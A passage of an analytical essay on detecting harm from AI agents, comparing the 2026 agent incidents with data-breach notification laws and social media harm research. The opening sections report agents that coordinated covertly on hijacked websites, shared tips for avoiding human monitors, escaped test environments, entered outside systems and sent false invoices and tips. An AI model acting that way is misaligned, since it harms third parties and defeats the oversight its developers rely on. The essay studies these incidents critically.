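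Within hours of the wiki report, an independent German researcher was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. The researcher had set an AI agent to search for odd usernames and phrases that OpenAI's agents had reused. An online volunteer group called Swarmchasers soon had at least 14 websites on its list, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most held only a handful of posts. The volunteers had detected agents but could not trace most of the sites to any company, even with thousands of messages to compare.

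This supports the argument from repetition, since one success exposed many earlier failures. But most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page date from May or June, so at least ten happened before the intrusion that made anyone search. Those incidents did little damage, as far as anyone knows, but ten failures before the first public warning would be much worse if the agents could do permanent harm.

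The chain also depended on disclosures that no American law required. Hugging Face chose to publish, and OpenAI chose to name itself. OpenAI might have found it hard to stay silent, because the victim had already told the public and the authorities. In the wiki case, the victim had told nobody, and OpenAI stayed silent until reporters had the story. Two cases are too few to prove that publicity made the difference, but they fit Greenblatt's observation that companies are under more pressure to disclose when outsiders are involved. That pressure may also depend on the outsiders speaking first.

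The companies made real but narrow corrections after the discoveries. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks a model trying to leave its test environment. OpenAI stopped models from using the live internet during training and testing. But 19 of the 20 visa applications date from August, after Anthropic had reviewed its cybersecurity tests and published the results. Anthropic had made corrections in the kind of work where the first harms appeared, but not yet in other work done by its models.

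Governments also responded. Several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and on 9 October the White House declared that AI companies must report incidents and repair the damage, a duty that its task force called "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this duty or what the penalties would be. The declaration counts against Elmore's pessimism about warnings more than a hearing would, but it falls well short of a lasting limit.

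The evidence is also mixed for people who want disclosure first. Hugging Face, the wiki moderator and PyPI all detected something but could not trace it, and identifiers or shared logs would have helped all three. These would have helped the police and the State Department much less, because nobody there was looking for a source. Those victims needed the developer to read its own records and tell them promptly.

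The record offers some reassurance about the worry that dangerous agents will hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and OpenAI's agents left thousands of public messages, many under OpenAI's name. OpenAI's agents did, however, share tips for avoiding human monitors and protect their pages from deletion. So far, agents have gone unnoticed mainly because nobody was looking, which is easier to correct than skilful concealment. However, this kind of search can only find agents that are careless about hiding.

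### The incidents that nobody has counted

All these proportions come from incidents that somebody eventually found. Nobody knows how many times agents harmed third parties in 2026. Victims, researchers and developers have found a large share of the cases if there were 50, but almost none if there were 5,000. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure can't serve as the total, because it probably mixes trivial events with serious ones, and many may have affected nobody outside the companies.

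The table also understates how long incidents take to detect, because it includes only those that have been found. The lags for undiscovered incidents are still growing, so the true average is longer than the table's. Their absence also makes recent detection look faster than it is. The latest incident on OpenAI's page happened on 6 October and was public by the 16th. That short lag may reflect the monitoring that the company added after the summer, but any October incident that takes six months to find will not appear until the spring.

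Public databases cannot fill the gap because they depend mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects 12 reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, of which eight are news articles, three are company statements and one is by independent researchers. Its editors had to infer the date of the attack from Hugging Face's account, and they explained their reasoning in dated notes. Before 7 October, no database could have included the false tip to the Philadelphia police unless Anthropic had told its editors about it.

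The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from the news. It produced two entries for the wiki case on the day the story broke. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates them to May 2023. Both dates are wrong, because the agents began posting in May 2026. Two days after these entries, a third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combined the wiki case with the Hugging Face intrusion, which already had two entries of its own.

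Two events had five entries in the database. Anyone counting entries would overcount well-publicised incidents and miss unpublicised ones, and anyone using the dates to study trends would date agents' website takeovers three years too early. The summaries are labelled as AI-generated, so a careful reader would check them, but a program that downloads the whole database might not.

Statisticians have a standard way of estimating what two incomplete lists have both missed. Suppose one list contains n₁ incidents, a second contains n₂, and m incidents are on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all N incidents, it should catch the same share of the first list as it does of the whole:

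m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers find 40 incidents in their logs, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, which leaves about 42 that nobody has found.

The method assumes that an incident's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other, which is plainly false for AI agents. Agents that leave thousands of public messages are easier for everyone to find, while a visa application leaves nothing that a volunteer could search for. Suppose there are 400 incidents, 100 conspicuous and 300 hidden. Developers find 60 of the conspicuous ones and 30 of the hidden ones, 90 in total. Outsiders find 50 conspicuous ones, of which 30 are also on the developers' list, and no hidden ones. The formula gives an estimate of 90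 × 50 / 30 = 150 incidents. Since the two lists together contain 110, the estimate implies that 40 remain undiscovered, when the real number is 290.

Another problem with the real lists is that people used one to make another. Satter and Seetharaman, in *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the findings of six sets of investigators for Reuters. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites and the Nightingale group 23, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gave a lower figure on the same day. Many of the investigators had searched for text or usernames that matched those on DseWiki. If 16 sites were on both of the longer lists (the overlap is invented), the formula would give 18 × 23 / 16, or about 26 sites. A total so close to the groups' own counts would show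 only that they had followed the same clues, not that the search was nearly complete, because agents that left different traces could not appear on either list. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale group told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Comparing the outsiders' list with OpenAI's has the opposite problem. The investigators counted sites that OpenAI had not disclosed, so the lists cannot overlap and the formula gives no answer. It is also not always possible to tell whether two entries describe the same event. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the names of affected bodies at the request of some of them. Lists also differ in what they count as one incident. Anthropic counts four test runs that attacked one company as a single incident, and the 20 visa applications could be counted as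 one incident or as 20.

A random sample of agent activity would give a better estimate, because it doesn't depend on which incidents attract attention. Suppose a reviewer examines 50,000 runs chosen at random from 5 million and finds two that harmed outsiders. The best estimate is 200 harmful runs in total, though with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720. Measuring rare harms requires very large samples, and only the developers have the records to draw them from.

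Outside reviewers have had limited access to those records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood Research and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it gave them only a few days in its offices and records from only about the week of the breach. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. With that access, reviewers could properly sample one company's records, but not the records of agents that other companies or private individuals run.

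## What data breaches show about tracing harm to its source

The agent incidents of 2026 are too recent to show what complaints, lawsuits and lost customers achieve over many years. Data breaches, in which an organisation loses control of people's personal records, have a longer history. American states have required companies to disclose breaches since 2003, so researchers have had time to measure the results. A breach resembles harm done by an AI agent because the people affected usually can't see it happen. If a criminal later uses their details, they often can't tell which company lost the data.

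### One victim and three companies

Suppose Joan's dental insurer, her phone company and a firm that ran the payroll for a school where she once taught have each lost her name, date of birth and Social Security number. Nothing changes that she could notice. Two years later somebody opens a credit card in her name and spends $4,000, and she finds out when a debt collector calls.

Joan now knows about the fraud, but her Social Security number is the same whichever company it came from. If the details must have come from one of the three, the chance that they came from the phone company is roughly

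P(phone company | fraud) = p / (p + d + w)

where p, d and w are the shares of stolen records that criminals go on to use from the phone company, the dental insurer and the payroll firm. With invented shares of 2, 1.5 and 1 per cent, the chances are 44 per cent for the phone company, 33 per cent for the insurer and 22 per cent for the payroll firm. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Joan could be certain that one of the three companies was responsible and still be unable to prove it against any of them.

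If the phone company is the only firm that discovers its breach and writes to her, she will probably blame it, and people in her position would usually be wrong. She would not suspect the payroll firm, which never noticed its own breach.

A small peculiarity in the data could identify the source. If the phone company had misspelled Joan's middle name and the card application repeated the mistake, the phone company would almost certainly be the source. The invented reference codes that Chocron and colleagues would feed to an AI agent work on the same principle. A bank could also compare victims. If 400 of 500 customers with the same kind of fraud had once been on that firm's payroll, but only one in 50 of its other customers had, the bank would have a strong lead that no single victim could find.

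Real victims are often as uncertain as Joan. Identity theft, in which criminals use someone else's details for gain, cost American companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, according to *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). Corporate breaches caused up to 35 per cent of the cases with a known source. A draft of the paper cites a phone survey in which 56 per cent of victims did not know how the thief had got their details. Professional investigators had trouble too. Researchers who studied 517 identity theft cases from the US Secret Service could determine the source in only about half.

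### How breaches come to light

A company can't warn anyone about a breach until it discovers it. Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in an organisation's systems before being detected. In the cases that the Google-owned security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also gives the shares of organisations that found the intrusion themselves and that heard about it from someone else.

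| How the organisation found out | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or monitoring | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider told it | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told it | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware attackers block access to a victim's files or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. Many victims first learn of the breach from the attackers, who have to announce themselves to get paid. An agent that sends false invoices by mistake has no such reason to reveal the error. The figures for all investigations include ransomware, so they probably make discovery look easier than it would be for agents.

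Organisations that found the intruder themselves took a median of about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Hugging Face, which detected OpenAI's agents in about two days, was faster than most. Some intrusions lasted much longer. The median was 122 days for espionage cases, and also for cases in which North Koreans had obtained IT jobs at the companies. Intruders who used a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days.

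Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If one of them discovers a 393-day intrusion, it has lost the records from the first 300 days, including those showing how the intruder got in. Mandiant warns that such an organisation may have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than occurred. It would then be warning its customers but giving them an inaccurate account of what the thief took.

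Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and asked it to investigate, and they predate the surge in breach reports in autumn 2026. Dwell time ends when the breached organisation learns of the intrusion, but people like Joan have to wait until the organisation works out whose records it lost and decides to tell them.

Yahoo's breach of August 2013 is an extreme case. The company learned of it in November 2016, when law enforcement brought it files that a third party claimed were Yahoo user data. According to Yahoo's *Notice of Data Breach* (2016), outside experts concluded that somebody had stolen data from more than a billion accounts, but the company could not identify the intrusion. The breach had gone undetected for 39 months, and Yahoo needed almost another year to establish its size. *Yahoo Raises Breach Estimate to Full 3 Billion Accounts* (Hackett, 2017) reports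 that the company announced in October 2017 that the thief had reached every account that existed at the time of the breach.

Yahoo discovered a separate breach within days, but the public did not learn of it until September 2016, 21 months after the intrusion. Yahoo's security team knew in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen the details of hundreds of millions of users. The SEC (2018), the American financial markets regulator, found that senior managers and the legal department had received reports of the breach, but that Yahoo failed to investigate properly or to consider adequately whether to tell investors. Better monitoring might have exposed the 2013 theft sooner, but it would have made little difference to the 2014 breach because the company already knew about it.

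Without admitting or denying the findings, Yahoo paid a $35 million penalty to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. That is about 7 cents for each of the 500 million accounts Yahoo reported as affected. The SEC did not charge it with failing to protect users.

### What the notification laws changed

California's 2003 law required businesses and state agencies to tell residents promptly if a breach exposed information that criminals could use for identity theft. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced it, attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". The duty depends on where the victim lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses Californians' records has to notify them. Eight more states had laws in force by the end of 2005, and another 19 followed in 2006. All fifty had one by 2018, according to *Do Data Breach Notification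 Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024).

Legislators hoped the laws would help people who received a notice protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit reports so that nobody could open a new account in their name. They also hoped companies would spend more on security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices. Under these laws, Joan might receive three letters, which would give her a list of possible sources but not tell her which company's records the thief had used. A company can't report a breach it hasn't discovered, so Yahoo's users got no warning of the 2013 theft for over three years.

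The number of reported data breaches rose after states began passing laws that required companies to disclose them. Romanosky and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that breaches became more common, because companies could previously have kept them secret. Researchers therefore couldn't judge the laws by counting breaches, so Romanosky and colleagues counted identity thefts instead.

They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, which made it possible to ask whether complaints in a state changed after its law took effect, relative to states without a law at the time. In simplified form, their model is

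log(identity theft complaints) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors

Here "law" is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before, and β is the law's effect. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for changes across the whole country, such as national news coverage. The other factors include income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

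Romanosky and colleagues estimated in their published paper that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Their estimate in the draft was 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 per cent. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison, and found no sign that they had. Stricter laws did not work measurably better than weaker ones, and the researchers found little evidence that the effect grew over time.

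The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the complaints covered every kind of identity theft, including thefts from wallets and letterboxes. If breaches caused 30 per cent of identity thefts and the laws reduced only those, a 5.7 per cent fall in all complaints would mean a fall of about 19 per cent in theft caused by breaches. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, because a notice may prompt someone to check their accounts and report a fraud they would otherwise have missed. A law could therefore reduce theft while increasing complaints. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles that mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

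The estimate also changed considerably during the research. An early version found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported a reduction of just 2 per cent, based on data up to 2007. Later versions covered more years and more states with laws, so they are probably more reliable, but the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight because it has changed so much.

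Kesari later studied two decades of these laws to find which provisions mattered. For each state, Kesari compared identity theft complaints with a weighted average of complaints in other states that had followed a similar path before the law changed. Kesari treated any gap that opened afterward as the effect of the law.

| What the law requires or allows | Estimated change in identity theft complaints |
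|---|---|
| Companies must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The duty to notify covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| Victims may sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must give notice even when they judge the risk to be low | About 5% more |

The results suggest that it matters who receives the information. A household that gets a letter can do little beyond watching its own accounts, while a regulator can investigate the company and recover money for victims. The increase in the last row could mean that people stop reading notices when most concern trivial breaches, or that extra notices lead people to report more of the fraud that was already happening.

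Not everyone accepts that the laws work at all. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled", and Kesari describes the earlier evidence as conflicting. The best-supported conclusion is that the laws greatly increased what the public knows about breaches and probably reduced identity theft modestly.

### Suing over a breach

Disclosure also gave lawyers information they could use in lawsuits. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, studied court records from more than 230 federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010. The odds that a company would be sued were 3.5 times higher if people had lost money, and six times lower if the company had offered free credit monitoring, a service that alerts people to new activity on their credit reports.

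In terms of probability rather than odds, if a breach would otherwise have had a 4 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit, financial harm would raise the chance to about 13 per cent, and free monitoring would lower it to about 0.7 per cent. Companies that offer monitoring may also handle breaches better in other ways, so the offer may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of the difference, companies can avoid most lawsuits with a remedy that many victims never use. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people affected accepted its offer of free monitoring.

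Companies settled 30 per cent more often when the people suing claimed a financial loss, or when a court had certified the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Class actions are the usual legal response to harm spread across many people, and a large enough breach leads to many of them. Yahoo faced at least 41 consumer class actions by May 2017, according to Reuters' *Yahoo says all three billion accounts hacked in 2013 data theft* (2017).

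Since then the US Supreme Court has made it harder to sue over a risk that has not yet led to harm. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly marked them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The court ruled that these people had suffered a concrete harm and could seek damages in federal court. The other 6,332 could not seek damages there, because TransUnion had not shown their files to anyone and a risk of future harm was not enough by itself.

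When the letters arrive, Joan can name the companies that lost her data, but she has not lost any money. After the fraud she has a clear loss, but federal courts also require her to trace it to the company she is suing, and three companies lost the same details. But some federal appeals courts have let victims sue before any fraud when thieves had published the stolen data or already misused part of it. State courts set their own rules. Breach lawsuits rose sharply after California passed a privacy law that lets victims of some breaches claim fixed damages without proving how much they lost.

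### Customers who stayed

People who cannot win in court can still take their business elsewhere, but few do. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of American adults for the research organisation RAND. According to JD Supra, 2,038 people responded in May and June 2015. About a quarter remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Only 11 per cent of people who had been through a breach stopped dealing with the company, and 77 per cent were highly satisfied with its response.

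Many of them had little at stake. About a third said the breach had cost them nothing, even counting the inconvenience. Among the rest, the median estimate was $500. Just under 6 per cent of everyone who had ever received a notice put the cost at $10,000 or more. Some people may also have found it hard to leave. In Help Net Security's *Why few US consumers penalize hacked companies?*, Lillian Ablon, who co-wrote the survey, notes that people can easily choose another shop but find it much harder to change their health insurer, mortgage company or employer.

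Some victims of data breaches cannot take their business away from the company responsible because they were never its customers. The credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach in 2017 that affected about 147 million Americans. Credit bureaus collect information about borrowers and sell it to lenders, so most of these people had never chosen to deal with Equifax. Their position was much like that of the strangers who received the false $12 invoices.

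The financial evidence suggests that companies felt little pressure after a breach, although losing 11 per cent of its customers would hurt most companies, and Hirschman thought a firm recovers best when only some of its customers leave. The draft by Romanosky and colleagues cites a 2006 study in which share prices fell by 0.6 per cent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, with no lasting effect. In another 2006 study, breached companies had faster sales growth over the next four quarters than companies without a breach, but worse overall performance. The retailer TJ Maxx disclosed a breach of more than 47 million customer records in early 2007 and reported costs of $178 million, but a year later its quarterly profit was up by 47 per cent.

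These financial results are nearly two decades old. Investors and customers may have become less forgiving since then, or they may have grown used to breaches. Half of the people in the RAND survey who remembered a breach notice from the previous year had received at least two, and people notified by several companies have less reason to think that a competitor would be safer.

Yahoo's most visible financial loss came from Verizon, the phone company that was buying its main business when the breaches became public. Verizon cut $350 million from the price, ten times the SEC's penalty. It could do this because it was a single buyer with a large sum at stake and had not yet completed the purchase. Yahoo's users together had far more at stake but no similar way to bargain.

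When Ablon and colleagues asked people what companies should do after a breach, 68 per cent said they would be highly satisfied by steps to prevent another one. They valued this more than money for the inconvenience. Felstiner and colleagues had noticed the same preference among people hurt by defective products. Customers who want better security but stay with the company and accept its free monitoring give it little reason to improve its security.

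### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

The history of data breaches supports the view that outsiders need information before ordinary correction can work. Most of what the public knows about breaches comes from companies that the law forced to disclose them. In the RAND survey, 56 per cent of people who had received a notice had not heard of the breach from any other source. But few people left a company after learning of its breach, and the courts gave limited help to those who had not yet lost money. If AI incident-reporting laws follow the same course, they will expose many more failures, and much of the correction will depend on whether regulators act on the reports. Under the new laws, reports do go to government bodies, the kind of disclosure that worked best in Kesari's study.

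Harm from agents could be easier to trace than a data breach, because developers may have much fuller logs of their agents than breached companies have of intruders. Intruders try to leave no record and sometimes delete the logs. Yahoo could not identify the 2013 intrusion even with outside experts and a copy of the stolen data, whereas Anthropic found three cases within a day of starting to search its test records. This advantage disappears if the developer deletes its logs before anyone looks, or if the agent runs on a private computer. The developer that holds the logs may also be at fault, and it has less reason to search them than the victim of a breach does.

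Victims of agents may also have a simpler legal case. A business that pays a false $12 invoice suffers a concrete harm immediately, whereas Joan had suffered none when her letters arrived. If an identifier on the invoice led back to the sender, the business would not have to choose between three suspects. But $12 would still be too little for the business to sue over on its own.

Notification may be harder for harm from agents than for data breaches, however. Breach laws can list the kinds of information that trigger a notice, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Agents can do harm in so many ways that legislators would struggle to write a similar list. A breached company also usually has contact details for the people whose records it lost, while a developer may know only the address of a server that its agent entered. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three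 organisations whose systems its models had entered.

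## What social media shows about harm spread over many people

Much of the harm that people blame on social media is harder to identify and measure than the harm from a data breach, which happens on a particular day and can cause financial losses that victims can calculate. A teenager who grows unhappy over three years of using Instagram may be unhappy because of the app, something else, or both. If the app made her only slightly worse off, she may never think of herself as harmed.

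Companies learned little about this kind of harm from complaints and lost customers. Journalists and courts eventually learned more, but they relied heavily on internal company documents, and the first verdicts took most of a decade.

### A harm that no single victim can show

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it became available to the general public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this gradual expansion to estimate the site's effect on students. They combined the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. In its simplest form, their comparison, like the one Romanosky and colleagues made between states, is

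effect of Facebook = change at colleges that got it − change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it

They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a unit based on how much students differ from one another. This is about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job, and is equivalent to two more students in every hundred having depression, on top of the 25 who would have had it anyway. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, perhaps because they compared their own social lives with the ones they saw on the site.

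Suppose these figures are exactly right, and that Facebook did not also prevent some cases. At a college with 100 students, 27 are now depressed instead of 25. For any one of the 27,

P(Facebook made the difference | depressed) = 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

Even the 44 per cent for Joan's likeliest suspect was too low to win in court. A student relying on these statistics alone would win only if Facebook had more than doubled the rate of depression. Yet among a million students, the same increase of two percentage points would mean 20,000 extra cases.

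Complaints would not have helped much either. If all 27 students had written to Facebook, 25 would have blamed it for an illness they would have had anyway, and the company could not have told which two were right.

To find an effect this small, someone has to compare large groups of people. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.085, a simple comparison needs about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A social media company can run a test of that size on its own users at little cost. Outside researchers have to pay volunteers or find a historical accident like the college expansion.

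### Users who would pay to be rid of the product

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 2,743 users before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked each user how much money they would want in return for deactivating Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose some of those who would accept less than $102, paid them to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of that group.

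People who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time offline, including with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported slightly better well-being (0.09 standard deviations). Weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook less than the comparison group.

Habit may partly explain why people demand $100 to give up something that makes them a little less happy. Another reason may be that leaving alone is much worse than leaving together. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this second explanation on American college students in the summer of 2023. People are in a collective trap when each chooses to use a product that they would prefer nobody had.

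Students first said how much money they would want to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then answered the same question, supposing the researchers had also asked every other participating student at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they chose whether every participating student, themselves included, would deactivate or nobody would. If a student preferred that everyone deactivate, the researchers offered the student increasing sums to cancel the shutdown, to find out how much money the student would give up for it.

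| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the main sample | 371 | 235 |
| Average sum users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average sum they wanted if the others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who preferred that everyone quit | 60% | 46% |
| Average sum non-users would pay for the users to quit | $65 | $39 |

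The arithmetic of the trap is easiest to see if a campus without TikTok counts as zero. The average user, who uses TikTok along with everyone else, is then at −$24. Quitting alone would make this user another $55 worse off:

−$24 − $55 = −$79

A person acting alone is better off staying on TikTok than leaving, but would be better off still if no one on campus used it. Students who did not use TikTok were already left out, so they provide a rough check on the −$79. They would pay $65 on average to end that situation.

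Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 for the shutdown, but the median Instagram user would have wanted $10 to accept it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students the same questions about map apps, which hurt non-users much less. On average, those students wanted money to give up maps even if everyone else lost them too, so the results for TikTok and Instagram probably don't come from a general dislike of technology companies.

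The experiment is better evidence that the trap exists than of how many people are in it. The shutdown never took place, because it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up and no university reached that target. Students asked about Instagram had estimated the chance of reaching it at 45 per cent on average. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. The answers also depended on the question. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users chose a four-week shutdown on campus, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

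Even so, the results explain why exit was such a poor signal. TikTok's managers could see that people kept using the app and would want a good deal of money to stop, but both would be true whether people enjoyed the app or were afraid to be without it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research for policymakers, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using an app they wished would disappear. Harm to non-users can also appear in a company's figures as growth because, as the paper points out, a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product.

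Hirschman's account of exit assumes that a dissatisfied customer has somewhere better to go. On social media, the value of the alternative depends on who else moves there. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a proposed American ban made all TikTok users leave at once than if only they left. A good rival app could therefore attract few of TikTok's unhappy users, because none of them wants to move first.

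### Why the evidence stayed in dispute

Researchers still disagree about how much harm there was to detect. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, takes the college study seriously but doubts that it shows Facebook harmed students' mental health. Facebook reached elite universities such as Harvard first and many community colleges last, so the study relies on comparing two very different groups of students. Students at the first colleges had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues later attributed to the site.

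The study's method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at every group of colleges. To take an invented example where this is false, suppose that 30 per cent of students at the early colleges and 20 per cent at the late ones were depressed to begin with, and that a national trend then raised every college's rate by a tenth. Depression would rise three points at the early colleges, to 33 per cent, and two points at the late ones, to 22 per cent. The formula would count the extra point as an effect of Facebook even if Facebook had no effect.

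When Braghieri and colleagues left out the first group of colleges, their estimate fell from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040. The true effect could then plausibly lie between about −0.02 and 0.14, a range that includes both zero and the original estimate. Braghieri's team replied to Eckles that dropping this group could lower the estimate even if the harm is real, because its students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook the longest. Eckles answered that if these students were at higher risk from the start, it is more doubtful that their mental health would have changed in step with everyone else's without Facebook.

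Eckles discloses having worked for Facebook and Twitter, but the criticism is based on tables that Braghieri and colleagues published. They also warn that their results cover Facebook as it was between 2004 and 2006, before it had many of the features that people now worry about. Allcott's experiment does not depend on comparing colleges, and it found harm of a similar size on a different measure. A small average harm therefore seems more likely than none, but neither study provides much evidence about the effect of growing up with Instagram.

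The companies were in a much better position to find out. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The filing described a 2020 project called Mercury, in which Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the results. Meta says it stopped because the study was flawed. That may be true, since people in such experiments know whether they have quit and may expect to feel better. Braghieri and colleagues see the same problem in the published experiments. But outsiders could not judge Meta's study for five years, because they did not know about it.

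### Documents from inside the company

The most important disclosure about Instagram came from Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook who copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in 2021. She gave them to Congress, the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its Facebook Files series that September.

One internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A presentation from March 2020 reported that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told Congress that research suggested social apps could benefit mental health.

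Parents and psychologists already suspected that Instagram was bad for some girls. The public now learned that the company's own researchers had asked the girls, and that staff had been discussing the answers for about two years. But the answers were the teenagers' own opinions about what had caused their feelings, so they did not settle how much harm the app did. Facebook replied that the 32 per cent were a share of girls who already had problems with body image, and that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who had them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents were much better evidence of what the company had been told than of what the app had done, and this difference later mattered in court.

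Some responses were quick. Within two weeks of the first article about teenage girls, Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021, and state attorneys general announced an investigation the next month. Larger changes took much longer. Instagram did not introduce teen accounts, which are private by default and limit who can contact the user, until September 2024. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse without a vote.

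The Facebook Files seem to have helped families recognise an injury, much as the Chicago woman's television interview did for other people the police had searched. The Files also gave lawyers an idea of which documents to ask for.

### From leaked slides to verdicts

Thousands of families, school districts and other public bodies have sued social media companies over harm to minors. In October 2022 American courts gathered the federal cases before one judge in Oakland, California, and a year later 33 states added a joint lawsuit against Meta. Another group of cases is in California state court in Los Angeles. Grouping the cases lets people with similar claims share the cost of obtaining company documents and hiring experts, which few families could afford alone. The judges choose a few cases to try first, and the results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

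In March 2026, the jury in the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a verdict awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Snap and TikTok, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. By the earlier calculation, an average depressed student who blamed Facebook had a 7 per cent chance of being right. The jury, however, was judging one woman's case and could consider how she had used the apps, what else was happening in her life and how the companies had designed their products.

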